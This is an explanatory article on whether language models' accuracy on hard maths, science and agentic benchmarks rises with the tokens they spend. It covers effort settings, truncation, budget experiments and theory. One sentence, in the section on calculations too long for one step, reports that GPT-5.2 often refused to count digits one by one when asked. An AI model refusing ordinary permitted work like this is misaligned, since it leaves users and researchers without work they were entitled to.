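# Does accuracy on hard reasoning benchmarks track the number of tokens a language model spends?

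## What is being counted, and what could "accuracy tracks tokens" mean?

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Since late 2024, the leading developers have trained their models to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The length of this reasoning now often appears next to a model's test score, so readers wonder whether the two are related. Token counts serve here as a rough measure of test-time compute, the computation used to produce an answer, excluding training. The measure is rough because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

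"Accuracy tracks tokens" can mean at least three things. A model might score higher when allowed to write more. A model's longer answers might be right more often than its shorter ones. Or models that write a lot might outscore models that write little. The same results can support one of these claims and contradict another.

### Reasoning models and the tokens they write

Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace, working through a question step by step. OpenAI's o1 made the idea popular in 2024. About four months later, DeepSeek released its R1 model and described how it was trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the kind of attempt that earned a reward more likely.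 The checker can be algebra software for maths or a set of tests for code.

In the R1 recipe, the reward depended only on the final answer and its format, so it did not directly favour long or short chains of thought. Developers who want to control length have to add a term for it to the reward.

Users of commercial models often never see the chain of thought. In its developer guide for models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI explains that it hides the reasoning tokens but reports their number with each response and bills them as output tokens. That number ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Output tokens therefore include both the reasoning and the visible answer. Some published totals also include the input, which is everything the model reads. Including it makes little difference for a single maths question, but a model that works with tools over many steps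 re-reads a growing history at each step, so the input can make up much of the total.

### How a score comes about, and on which tests

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Models pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and careful evaluators run each question several times. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses ten attempts per question on one maths test and four on a science test. It reports both mean@k, the average accuracy over k attempts, and pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any one of the k attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt at every question would have a mean@10 of 30% and a pass@10 of about 97%, but it would use ten attempts' worth of tokens to reach 97%. Pass@1, the figure in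 many model announcements, is accuracy on a single attempt.

Six tests recur in this literature. One is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour, 15-question competition paper from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading trivial. But with so few questions, each one is worth almost seven percentage points of the score on a single paper.

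*Omni-MATH* (2024) is a much larger collection of Olympiad-level mathematics problems, graded by difficulty and covering over 33 subfields. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, used 4,428 of its problems and had a second language model, Omni-Judge, mark the answers. They acknowledge that Omni-Judge may disagree with human markers.

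FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is harder still. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones fit for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research mathematics. The model submits its answer as a short Python function. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the group addressed errors in 42% of the problems in an update on 12 June 2026, which left 338 problems. Scores from before that date are therefore from a somewhat different test.

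GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers expert knowledge across many disciplines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to grade HLE answers. CritPt is the physics counterpart of FrontierMath. Epoch AI describes it as 71 challenges modelled on entry-level research projects, which the physicists who created it broke down into roughly 190 smaller checkpoints. Its answers, such as arrays of numbers or symbolic expressions, are hard to guess and easy for a program to check.

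### Budgets, effort settings and actual use

A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model is allowed to use on a task. A model with a budget of 100,000 tokens may well stop after 3,000, so a chart of accuracy against budget can look quite different from a chart of accuracy against average tokens used, even for the same set of runs.

When a model reaches the output limit a user has set, OpenAI's system returns the response marked as incomplete. This can happen before the visible answer begins, in which case the user pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens to start with. On a benchmark, a response cut off this way usually counts as wrong. On FrontierMath, a run ends at 1,000,000 tokens, including input, and a model that hasn't submitted an answer by then gets no point. To make this less likely, Epoch AI requires a model that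 has passed 660,000 tokens to submit an answer in its next message.

A limit that looks generous when it is set can later become too small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that on 13 November 2025 the group raised the budget tenfold because models were increasingly exceeding it. If a model kept hitting the old limit, its earlier score partly reflected that limit.

The word "budget" can also refer to two different limits within one experiment. McFadyen and colleagues allowed each model 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, within a total of 5 to 30 million tokens for the whole task. The first limits how long the model can think in one call, and the second limits how long it can keep trying.

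Effort settings, such as low, medium and high, are a different kind of control. Anthropic's *Effort*, the guide to this setting on its Claude models, calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher setting. The effort setting does not cut anything off, and a separate parameter sets the hard cap.

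Developers have taught models what reasoning levels such as "low" mean in several ways. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models with downloadable weights, released in August 2025. The level is set by a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. OpenAI trained the models to write longer chains of thought, on average, at higher levels.

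*K2-V2* (2025) describes teaching a model three effort levels by example. Its developers used gpt-oss-120b to help write the training examples, and began the chain of thought with a different marker for each level. At low and medium effort, the model's answers were fairly constant in length. At high effort, their lengths varied widely, which the developers interpreted as a sign that the model can adjust the length of its answers to the problem.

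With reinforcement learning, developers can put a price on length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate training for each effort mode, each with its own length penalty and its own limit on how much text the model can hold at once. The top mode also gets an extra instruction in the system prompt that demands exhaustive deliberation. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets out a version in which the effort value is an input to the model and sets the budget for each training attempt. The system terminates an attempt that exhausts its budget and gives it no reward for correctness. On top of that comes a penalty proportional to length. In simplified form:

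reward = c − λn

Here c is 1 for a correct answer within the budget and 0 otherwise, n is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. Of two correct attempts, the shorter one gets the higher reward. During training, the effort setting therefore acts as a token budget, and the model is penalized for exceeding it. After release, the model just tends to write about as much as was rewarded at that setting during training.

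OpenAI states that its models use fewer tokens for simpler tasks. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks and concluded that the effort setting behaves more like a fixed multiplier than an upper limit. On command-line tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, moving from low to extra-high multiplied the average cost by 2.5. Both statements can be true, because an easy question can cost less than a hard one at any given setting, while a higher setting raises the cost of both.

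Effort labels also mean different things on different models. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat a request for medium effort as high, and that GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5. A table that compares several models "at high effort" therefore does not hold the amount of thinking constant.

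### Three comparisons, one of them an experiment

In a budget experiment, a researcher tests whether tokens help by changing one model's budget or effort setting and holding everything else fixed. Sun and colleagues did this, keeping the tasks and prompts the same within each model and benchmark. If the score then changes by more than chance would explain, the setting caused the change.

In a budget experiment, the tester sets the effort level, which changes the token count but can also change how the model works. Sun and colleagues found that at higher effort, models working with tools also checked their own work more and searched more often for ready-made solutions. DeepSeek-V4's top mode comes with different instructions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole setting, and the extra tokens are only the most visible part of it.

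The within-model correlation is the relationship between answer length and correctness for a single model at a single setting. It is observational, since nobody assigns the lengths and the questions largely determine them. Ballon and colleagues sorted Omni-MATH into four tiers of difficulty and found that all three reasoning models they tested used more tokens, on average, as the tiers got harder, while accuracy generally fell. Difficulty is thus a confounder. It increases length and lowers accuracy, so it can produce a negative correlation even if every extra token helps.

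The cross-model correlation, also observational, compares different models by their average token use and accuracy. Its weakness is that models differ in nearly everything, including size, training data and verbosity (the tendency to use more tokens than other models for the same work). Ballon and colleagues found that o3-mini at medium effort beat the older o1-mini with an almost identical distribution of token counts, so a longer chain of thought does not explain the improvement.

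*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, shows two of these comparisons pointing in opposite directions, so neither settles the question alone. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did better at high effort than at medium, but they also spent more tokens on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right.

In a hypothetical example, two models, A and B, take a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Someone then doubles the tokens each model spends on the hard questions but not on the easy ones.

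| Invented models | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 tokens, 95% right | 8,000 tokens, 40% right | 4,500 tokens, 67.5% right |
| B | 3,000 tokens, 85% right | 15,000 tokens, 20% right | 9,000 tokens, 52.5% right |
| A, hard questions doubled | 1,000 tokens, 95% right | 16,000 tokens, 50% right | 8,500 tokens, 72.5% right |
| B, hard questions doubled | 3,000 tokens, 85% right | 30,000 tokens, 28% right | 16,500 tokens, 56.5% right |

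A normal benchmark report would contain only the first two rows. In those rows, each model's long answers are much less accurate than its short ones: 40% against 95% for A, and 20% against 85% for B. B also uses twice as many tokens as A and scores 15 points lower. Both correlations are negative, so a reader could easily conclude that long reasoning does harm.

In the last two rows, doubling the tokens spent on hard questions raises A's accuracy on those questions by 10 points and B's by 8, so their overall scores rise by 5 and 4 points. Someone who cut B's tokens on hard questions because of the correlations would probably have lowered its accuracy. After the doubling, A uses 8,500 tokens, slightly fewer than the 9,000 B used at the start, and scores 20 points higher than B did then. The gap between the models has grown at nearly equal spending, so B's extra tokens did not cause its lower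 score.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If a developer releases a model that is both better trained and wordier than its last one, accuracy and token count will be positively correlated across the two models, even if the extra words did nothing to improve accuracy.

### What "log-linear" means

Budget experiments often come with the claim that accuracy grows log-linearly with tokens, the pattern that became well known with o1. It means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of points. As a formula:

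accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of tokens and b is the gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in tokens. The results fall on a straight line when each step along the chart's horizontal axis multiplies the tokens by ten, and a sets the height of that line.

If b = 20, a model that scores 40% with 1,000 tokens will score 60% with 10,000 and 80% with 100,000 (these numbers are again invented). Each doubling adds about 6 points, but doubling from 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 more, while doubling from 50,000 takes 50,000 more. The number of extra tokens needed for the next point grows in proportion to the number already used, so a straight line on such a chart describes steeply diminishing returns. The line must also end, because one more tenfold increase, to a million tokens, takes this model to 100%.

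OpenAI reports "log-linear returns" on most tasks for the gpt-oss models. With no tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4%, 80.0% and 92.5% on AIME 2025 at low, medium and high effort. On GPQA Diamond it scored 67.1%, 73.1% and 80.1%, and on HLE 5.2%, 8.6% and 14.9%. From the first step to the second, the gain shrinks on AIME from 29.6 points to 12.5 and nearly doubles on HLE from 3.4 to 6.3. These uneven gains alone don't count against a log-linear law, because each increase in effort may not multiply the tokens by the same factor. Testing the law requires token counts. OpenAI did plot accuracy against average length for AIME and GPQA, but three effort levels give only three points per curve, and many curves that flatten out would pass close to all of them.

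## Does the same model score higher when it may spend more tokens?

A model usually scores higher when it may spend more tokens, up to a point. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 42 points higher on AIME 2025 at high effort than at low effort, and accuracy also rose with the token budget in most experiments on hard maths. The reason varies. Extra tokens may let a model work out answers it could not reach before, or they may only give it more guesses or let it finish answers that a smaller budget would have cut off. These effects look much alike on a chart of accuracy against tokens.

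### The o1 chart of September 2024

The claim that a model scores higher when it thinks for longer is best known from a chart in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. The chart plots o1's accuracy on AIME against test-time compute on a log scale, and accuracy rises smoothly. Accuracy is measured as pass@1, which allows one attempt per problem, so the rise comes from longer thinking rather than more attempts. OpenAI did not explain how it varied the thinking time, and the horizontal axis shows compute, not tokens, so outsiders could not check the slope.

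The same announcement also reports AIME gains from parallel scaling, which means making several separate attempts at a question rather than reasoning longer in one. On the 2024 exams, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Sixty-four attempts use roughly 64 times as many tokens as one but added only 9 points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

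Voting among 64 attempts raised o1's score on GPQA Diamond by less than one percentage point, from 77.3%. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help on questions where the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

OpenAI also compared o1's 74% with the 12% scored by GPT-4o, its earlier model. Because these are different models, we can't tell from the gap how much the extra tokens contributed.

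### Forcing a model to stop early or keep going

In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to reproduce o1's rising curve. They made a model called s1 by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters, on only 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a stronger model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

"s1: Simple test-time scaling" controls the length of its model's reasoning using budget forcing. This method shortens the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends a chain of thought, which pushes the model to answer. It lengthens the reasoning by suppressing that marker whenever s1 would otherwise stop and appending the word "Wait", so that the model continues. Lengthening the reasoning this way raised s1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%.

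The two AIME 2024 exams have 30 questions in total, so this is a rise from 15 correct answers to 17, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested shortening and lengthening separately on s1 and several other models. When Wu shortened the reasoning with a token limit, accuracy rose with the limit on all four models where this was possible, including two that had never trained on long chains of thought. The rise was clear even for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does badly on AIME at any length. For most of the models, Wu set the highest limit at a length the model rarely exceeded. The score at that limit is therefore the model's normal score, and the slope shows how much the lower limits reduced it.

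Lengthening the reasoning had much less effect. s1's score was fairly steady for the first few "Wait"s, then fluctuated because the model kept changing its answer to the same problem. Wu also tried two "Wait"s on four other models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rose from 15.6% to 18.9%. The strongest of the four, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, stayed at 77.8%. After the first "Wait", it repeated its answer in 98.9% of cases.

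Wu argues that extra test-time compute is worthwhile only if it takes a model beyond its normal best, and cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero as an example. Its accuracy and answer length rose together during reinforcement learning. But its weights also changed throughout training, so the later versions might have scored higher even at the old length. The effort settings of gpt-oss-120b are better evidence because the weights stay the same. The model scores 42 points higher at high effort than at low, and it normally finishes its answer at both, so cut-off answers are unlikely to explain the gain.

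The s1 experiment shows that forcing a model to generate more tokens is a poor substitute for training it to use them. A model that has settled on an answer tends to repeat it when forced to continue.

### How truncation makes a curve rise

Truncated answers, the ones cut off at the budget, usually count as wrong. Suppose that the model doesn't know about the cap and would write the same text whatever the cap was. Then:

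accuracy at cap B = share of questions whose full answer is correct and at most B tokens long

As B grows, this share can only rise or stay level, even though the model does not become better at the questions. The share stops rising once the longest correct answer fits.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, under different token caps on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems. The model always picked its most probable next token, so a larger cap should only have let the same text continue. With a cap of 256 tokens, the model scored 51.55%, and the cap cut off 59.2% of its answers. At 512 tokens it scored 92.04%, with 3.0% cut off. At 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%, with 0.2% cut off.

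Verma also compared individual answers. On 512 of the questions, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Truncation can account for all of this 38-point gain. On the full set of 1,319 questions, raising the cap again to 4,096 changed only seven answers, correcting none and making one wrong. The average answer grew from 290 tokens to 293, so the model used almost none of the extra allowance.

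GSM8K is easy, and the main runs apparently had Qwen3-8B's long reasoning mode switched off. In a separate run with that mode on and a cap of 256 tokens, the chain of thought used all 256 and accuracy was 8.4%. These results show the effect of truncation, but not where extra tokens stop helping on a hard benchmark.

For harder maths there is a sweep by Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, a paper mainly about training models to write less. It covers six models on four maths tests, with caps from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The AIME 2025 scores were:

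| Model | 1K cap | 4K cap | 8K cap | 16K cap | 32K cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 20.0% | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GLM-Air | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 83.3% |
| Hunyuan3 | 0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Step-Flash | 0% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 56.7% |

The gains are very large, and probably most or all of them come from truncating fewer answers. With the 4K cap, GLM-Air and Qwen3-Next-80B averaged exactly 4,096 tokens per AIME question, so all their answers hit the limit.

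Zeng and colleagues probably reused the same answers throughout the sweep, cutting them at different points. Gemini 3 Flash's average length was the same with the 16K and 32K caps, at 8,332 tokens on AIME and 2,830 on MATH-500, another of the tests. Fresh runs with random sampling would almost never match so exactly. If the researchers did reuse the answers, the formula above applies exactly, and the table shows how long each model's correct answers are.

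This procedure can even produce a log-linear curve. Across all four tests, Qwen-3.6-Plus scored 21.0%, 38.5%, 55.9% and 80.0% with caps of 4K, 8K, 16K and 32K tokens. The first two doublings added 17.5 and 17.4 points, and the third added 24.1. A nearly straight line like this can appear without any improvement in reasoning if the lengths of the correct answers are spread fairly evenly on a log scale. A straight line on a log chart is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a model reasons better when it thinks for longer.

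A user who caps Gemini 3 Flash at 4,000 tokens on questions like these will still get few right answers. But how much accuracy falls depends on what happens at the cap. When Wu forced models to answer there, s1 could still be right with only a third of its usual text. The Qwen2.5 models, which write shorter and less repetitive solutions, began to lose correct answers when cut about 100 tokens short. Scoring every unfinished answer as wrong therefore overstates how much the missing tokens would have helped, especially for models that reach an answer early and then keep checking it.

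### Budgets of millions of tokens

In June 2026 McFadyen and colleagues published an experiment with far larger budgets. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026 and have since been superseded. The five main benchmarks were FrontierMath, HLE, HealthBench (the hard subset of a test based on medical conversations), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering). Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, the software told the model after each submission whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other five, the software only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

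A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Whenever its context passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. An attempt ended when the model ran out of tokens or when a second language model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. In runs with feedback, a fully correct submission also ended the attempt.

Each call was still limited to 16,000 reasoning tokens, so a larger budget allowed more turns, tool use and submissions, but not a longer chain of thought within a call. The experiment tests whether models benefit from continuing to work on a problem, which is not the question behind the o1 chart.

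McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each benchmark's typical published token budget with the score at their own cap. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Gain in points, with spread across models | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
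| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath result is the most relevant to hard maths but the least reliable. The spread is nearly as large as the gain, so some models benefited far more than others. Each model made 120 attempts at only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means 14 more correct attempts. The problems come from FrontierMath's public set, and McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

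They describe the two software benchmarks as having little headroom, but TerminalBench's small gain mostly reflects a small increase in budget, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. Its gain per tenfold increase in tokens is close to FrontierMath's. HealthBench is the exception, with almost no improvement from a budget more than 600 times as large.

The budgets include input tokens, so only part of a tenfold increase goes to text the model writes. If a model re-reads 100,000 tokens of history at each step and then writes 16,000, a budget of 10 million tokens covers about 86 steps, in which the model writes roughly 1.4 million tokens. The starting points for HLE and HealthBench are also uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues list the typical limits of 64,000 and 16,000 as output tokens in one place and as total tokens in another. If the published limits cover only output, measuring from the same number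 of total tokens starts from a tighter limit and may overstate the gain.

To see whether a curve was still rising at the end, they calculated its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 61% at 10 million, the slope is 1 / log₁₀(2), or about 3.3. The paper describes a slope below 1 as weak remaining growth, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

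On a small test, a single success can put a model over that threshold. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 attempts with feedback and 60 without, so one success is worth 1.7 points. If one attempt succeeds between 5 and 10 million tokens, the slope is 5.5 and the model counts as still improving. McFadyen and colleagues found that Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off earlier on FrontierMath while the later models generally kept gaining, but the result for any one model could depend on a single attempt. On HLE without feedback, five of the six models levelled off before the cap. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the first 16,000 tokens.

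### What counts as solved

McFadyen and colleagues did not run each model separately at every budget. They ran it once with the full budget and recorded when it first submitted a correct answer. For the tests marked right or wrong, the curve for one attempt is:

S(t) = 1 if the model has submitted a correct answer by the time it has used t tokens, and 0 otherwise

The published curves average S(t) over many attempts. Since S(t) can go from 0 to 1 but never back, the curves can't fall. A model that submits the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one keeps its point, so this method can't detect harm from continuing too long.

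Allowing several submissions can also raise the score when the model gets no feedback, because the grader checks every submission against the correct answer. A user who receives several different answers usually has no answer key to show which one is right.

In a second analysis of the attempts without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission. This lowered scores on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. They report no loss on SWE-Bench Pro, but that can only be true of the last submission, because later submissions added 12.7 points there even without feedback. They say their findings on serial and parallel scaling held under all three scoring rules. A small pilot also suggested that a language model could pick the right submission often enough to recover much of the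 loss on some benchmarks.

Extra submissions contributed different amounts of the gain on the two academic tests. On HLE, allowing more than one submission added 17.3 points on average. The models had no tools and could reason for only 16,000 tokens per call, so they should normally have given their first answers well before 64,000 tokens. Nearly all of the 11.9-point gain beyond 64,000 tokens must therefore have come from later answers. Models needed 12 or 13 submissions on HLE to get 90% of the benefit from resubmitting, compared with three on FrontierMath.

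FrontierMath gives better evidence that working longer helps. In 11.7% of attempts, the first correct answer came after 1 million tokens, but in only 6.4% did it come on a second or later submission. So in at least 5.3% of attempts, the model needed more than 1 million tokens but was right on its first submission, which extra guesses can't explain.

Some of these models might have answered correctly at 1 million tokens if forced to answer then. Epoch AI forces models to answer at 660,000 tokens in its own FrontierMath tests. The improvement over an actual test with a limit of 1 million tokens might therefore be smaller than 11.7 points.

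### Feedback and separate attempts

Feedback gives a model information as well as prompting more work. A model told that its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another, while a model without feedback may keep it. On HLE, the gain beyond the typical budget was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. McFadyen and colleagues had removed HLE's multiple-choice questions, so the models could not just work through the options. Only the 8.3-point gain applies to someone who doesn't already know the answer, and only if they can recognise the right submission. On FrontierMath, the two gains were nearly equal, at 11.9 and 11.4 points.

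More submissions also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues checked this on HLE by having two stronger models re-mark a sample. The original grader had wrongly accepted one of 2,186 incorrect submissions, far too few to explain the gains.

They also compared two ways to divide a fixed budget. Serial scaling uses it all on one long attempt, while parallel scaling splits it among separate attempts, which they scored by pass@10. On HLE, one attempt with 5 million tokens solved 41.7% of the questions, while ten attempts with 500,000 tokens each solved 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the same split raised the score only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Dividing the budget was worthwhile on FrontierMath only at about 9 to 10 million tokens, when each attempt had nearly a million.

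Separate attempts seem to help more on HLE, and longer attempts more on FrontierMath. HLE questions have short answers and models get no tools, so a model can start over and reach a different answer with few tokens. On FrontierMath, models can run code and need time within an attempt to build on earlier results. Parallel scaling has the same weakness as the curves, because pass@10 assumes that someone can tell which of the ten attempts was right.

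### Why the institute's blog gives different percentages

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also described this research in a blog post, *More compute, more capability*, which reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. But the paper gives gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points for the same two tests.

The main reason is that the paper starts from typical budgets, 7.3 and 16 million tokens for these tests, while the blog post starts from 1 million, when many attempts at long software tasks are still unfinished.

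The blog's percentages are probably also relative increases, although AISI doesn't specify. It reports a rise of about 22% for maths and academic tasks. In the paper, the average FrontierMath score rose from roughly 50.8% to 62.5%. That is 11.7 percentage points, or a relative increase of 23%, which is close to the blog's figure. Reading the blog's 22% as percentage points would make the effect seem nearly twice as large as it was.

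### Newer models get more from a large budget

The main experiment tested six models, three generations from each company, and the later ones scored higher at large budgets on most tests. McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

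Regressions were used to estimate the expected change in reach, reliability and efficiency from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. On FrontierMath, reach rose by 63 percentage points and reliability by 61. On HLE, they rose by 19 and 22 points. Efficiency did not change significantly on either test, but it improved on AISI's own set of short hacking challenges, where the newest of ten models needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest.

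On FrontierMath, the newer models mostly solved more problems and solved them more consistently, with no clear change in tokens per solution. But these estimates come from 12 problems. There were only four that all six models could solve, too few for McFadyen and colleagues to repeat the efficiency comparison on a common set.

AISI suggests why the curves for long tasks rise so smoothly. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges, it found the smallest number of tokens any model had used to solve it. That number grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so each increase in the budget brings another group of longer tasks within range. A higher cap also lets longer answers through on a maths exam, but wordiness is less likely to explain the token counts here because they come from the shortest known solutions. AISI notes that the relationship varies a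 lot from task to task, and that it has only tested it on software and security work.

A fixed token budget can also distort how fast models appear to improve. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a given probability. On the hacking challenges, AISI estimated that the best recent models had a time horizon, at an 80% success rate, of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

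## Why can extra tokens raise accuracy, and where do the gains stop?

A budget experiment can show that a model scores higher with more tokens without showing how the model used them. It may have written out the intermediate results of a long calculation, made further attempts at the problem, or checked an earlier attempt. These uses stop raising accuracy at different points, so where the gains end depends partly on which use produced them.

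### Calculations too long for one step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Before it writes its next token, a model can do only about as many operations in sequence as it has layers. But each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the model can use that token from the first layer onward when it computes the next one. By writing down intermediate results, a model can do calculations that take far more steps than it has layers.

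Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, worked out how many tokens some problems need. They used a mathematical model of a transformer called BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle), which limits how much information can move through the network for each new token. If the input is split in two at any point, only an *a*-bit summary of the earlier part, computed without using the later part, and *b* individual tokens, chosen using the later part, can cross the split. A problem is BAPO-hard if no fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length.

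Take the problem of deciding whether a string of n zeros and ones has more ones than zeros. To answer in one step, the summary would have to contain something like the number of ones so far, and that number takes more bits as the string gets longer. With a chain of thought, the model can keep a running count, and each step needs only the last count and the next digit. The chain then has to grow with the string. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that, for large n,

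tokens needed ≥ C × n

where C is some constant above zero. In the proof, they construct two inputs that have different correct answers but send identical information across the cut at every step. The model then writes the same text for both and gets one of them wrong. Such a pair always exists if the chain of thought is too short.

They proved the same kind of bound for two other problems. One is finding two numbers in a list that, added to the list's last number, give a multiple of some fixed number. The other is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, where the tokens needed grow with the number of links. Some BAPO-hard problems need far fewer tokens. For example, if each entry in a list gives the position of another entry, following k of these pointers takes only k tokens, however long the list is.

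Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the three problems at sizes from 5 to 101, with 250 "yes" cases and 250 "no" cases at each size. With reasoning disabled, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, accuracy stayed near perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. On BAPO-easy tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, models could do almost perfectly without reasoning, and they didn't use more tokens on longer inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much less efficient, using 8,000 to 9,000 tokens to compare the ones and zeros in a string of 101 digits, and it was right only about 75% of the time on the longer strings.

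In another test, they turned off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to reason in its visible answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On the path and number-matching problems, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words gave near-perfect answers even at size 101. Since the problems stayed the same as the length changed, this is fairly direct evidence that some minimum length is necessary. It also suggests that GPT-5.2's normal reasoning was longer than necessary. The test didn't work for counting ones and zeros, because GPT-5.2 often refused to count digit by digit.

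On these problems, extra tokens help only up to a threshold, since high effort did no better than low. Accuracy would still rise gradually on a benchmark whose questions have many different thresholds. The theory can't give the threshold for an AIME question, which has no natural input size. It also doesn't cover models with tools, which could count the digits with one line of code.

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, looked for the feature of a problem that determines how much reasoning is best. They used ten kinds of puzzle that a simple machine can solve by moving between a fixed set of states. For example, a machine that checks whether a string has an even number of ones needs two states and makes one move per digit. Lee and colleagues varied the number of moves and states separately, and for each combination found the answer length at which a model was most often right.

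Across 11 models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, this best length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of moves and 0.23 with the number of states. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities lie on a rising straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means they lie on a falling straight line.) The correlation with states varied widely between models, from −0.88 to 0.84. The correlation with moves was at least 0.60 for every model, as we would expect if tokens mainly help a model get through a sequence of steps.

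### More attempts at the same problem

Tokens can also buy more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a single problem, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt has probability p = 0.05 of being correct, pass@20 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and the 20 attempts use about 20 times as many tokens as one.

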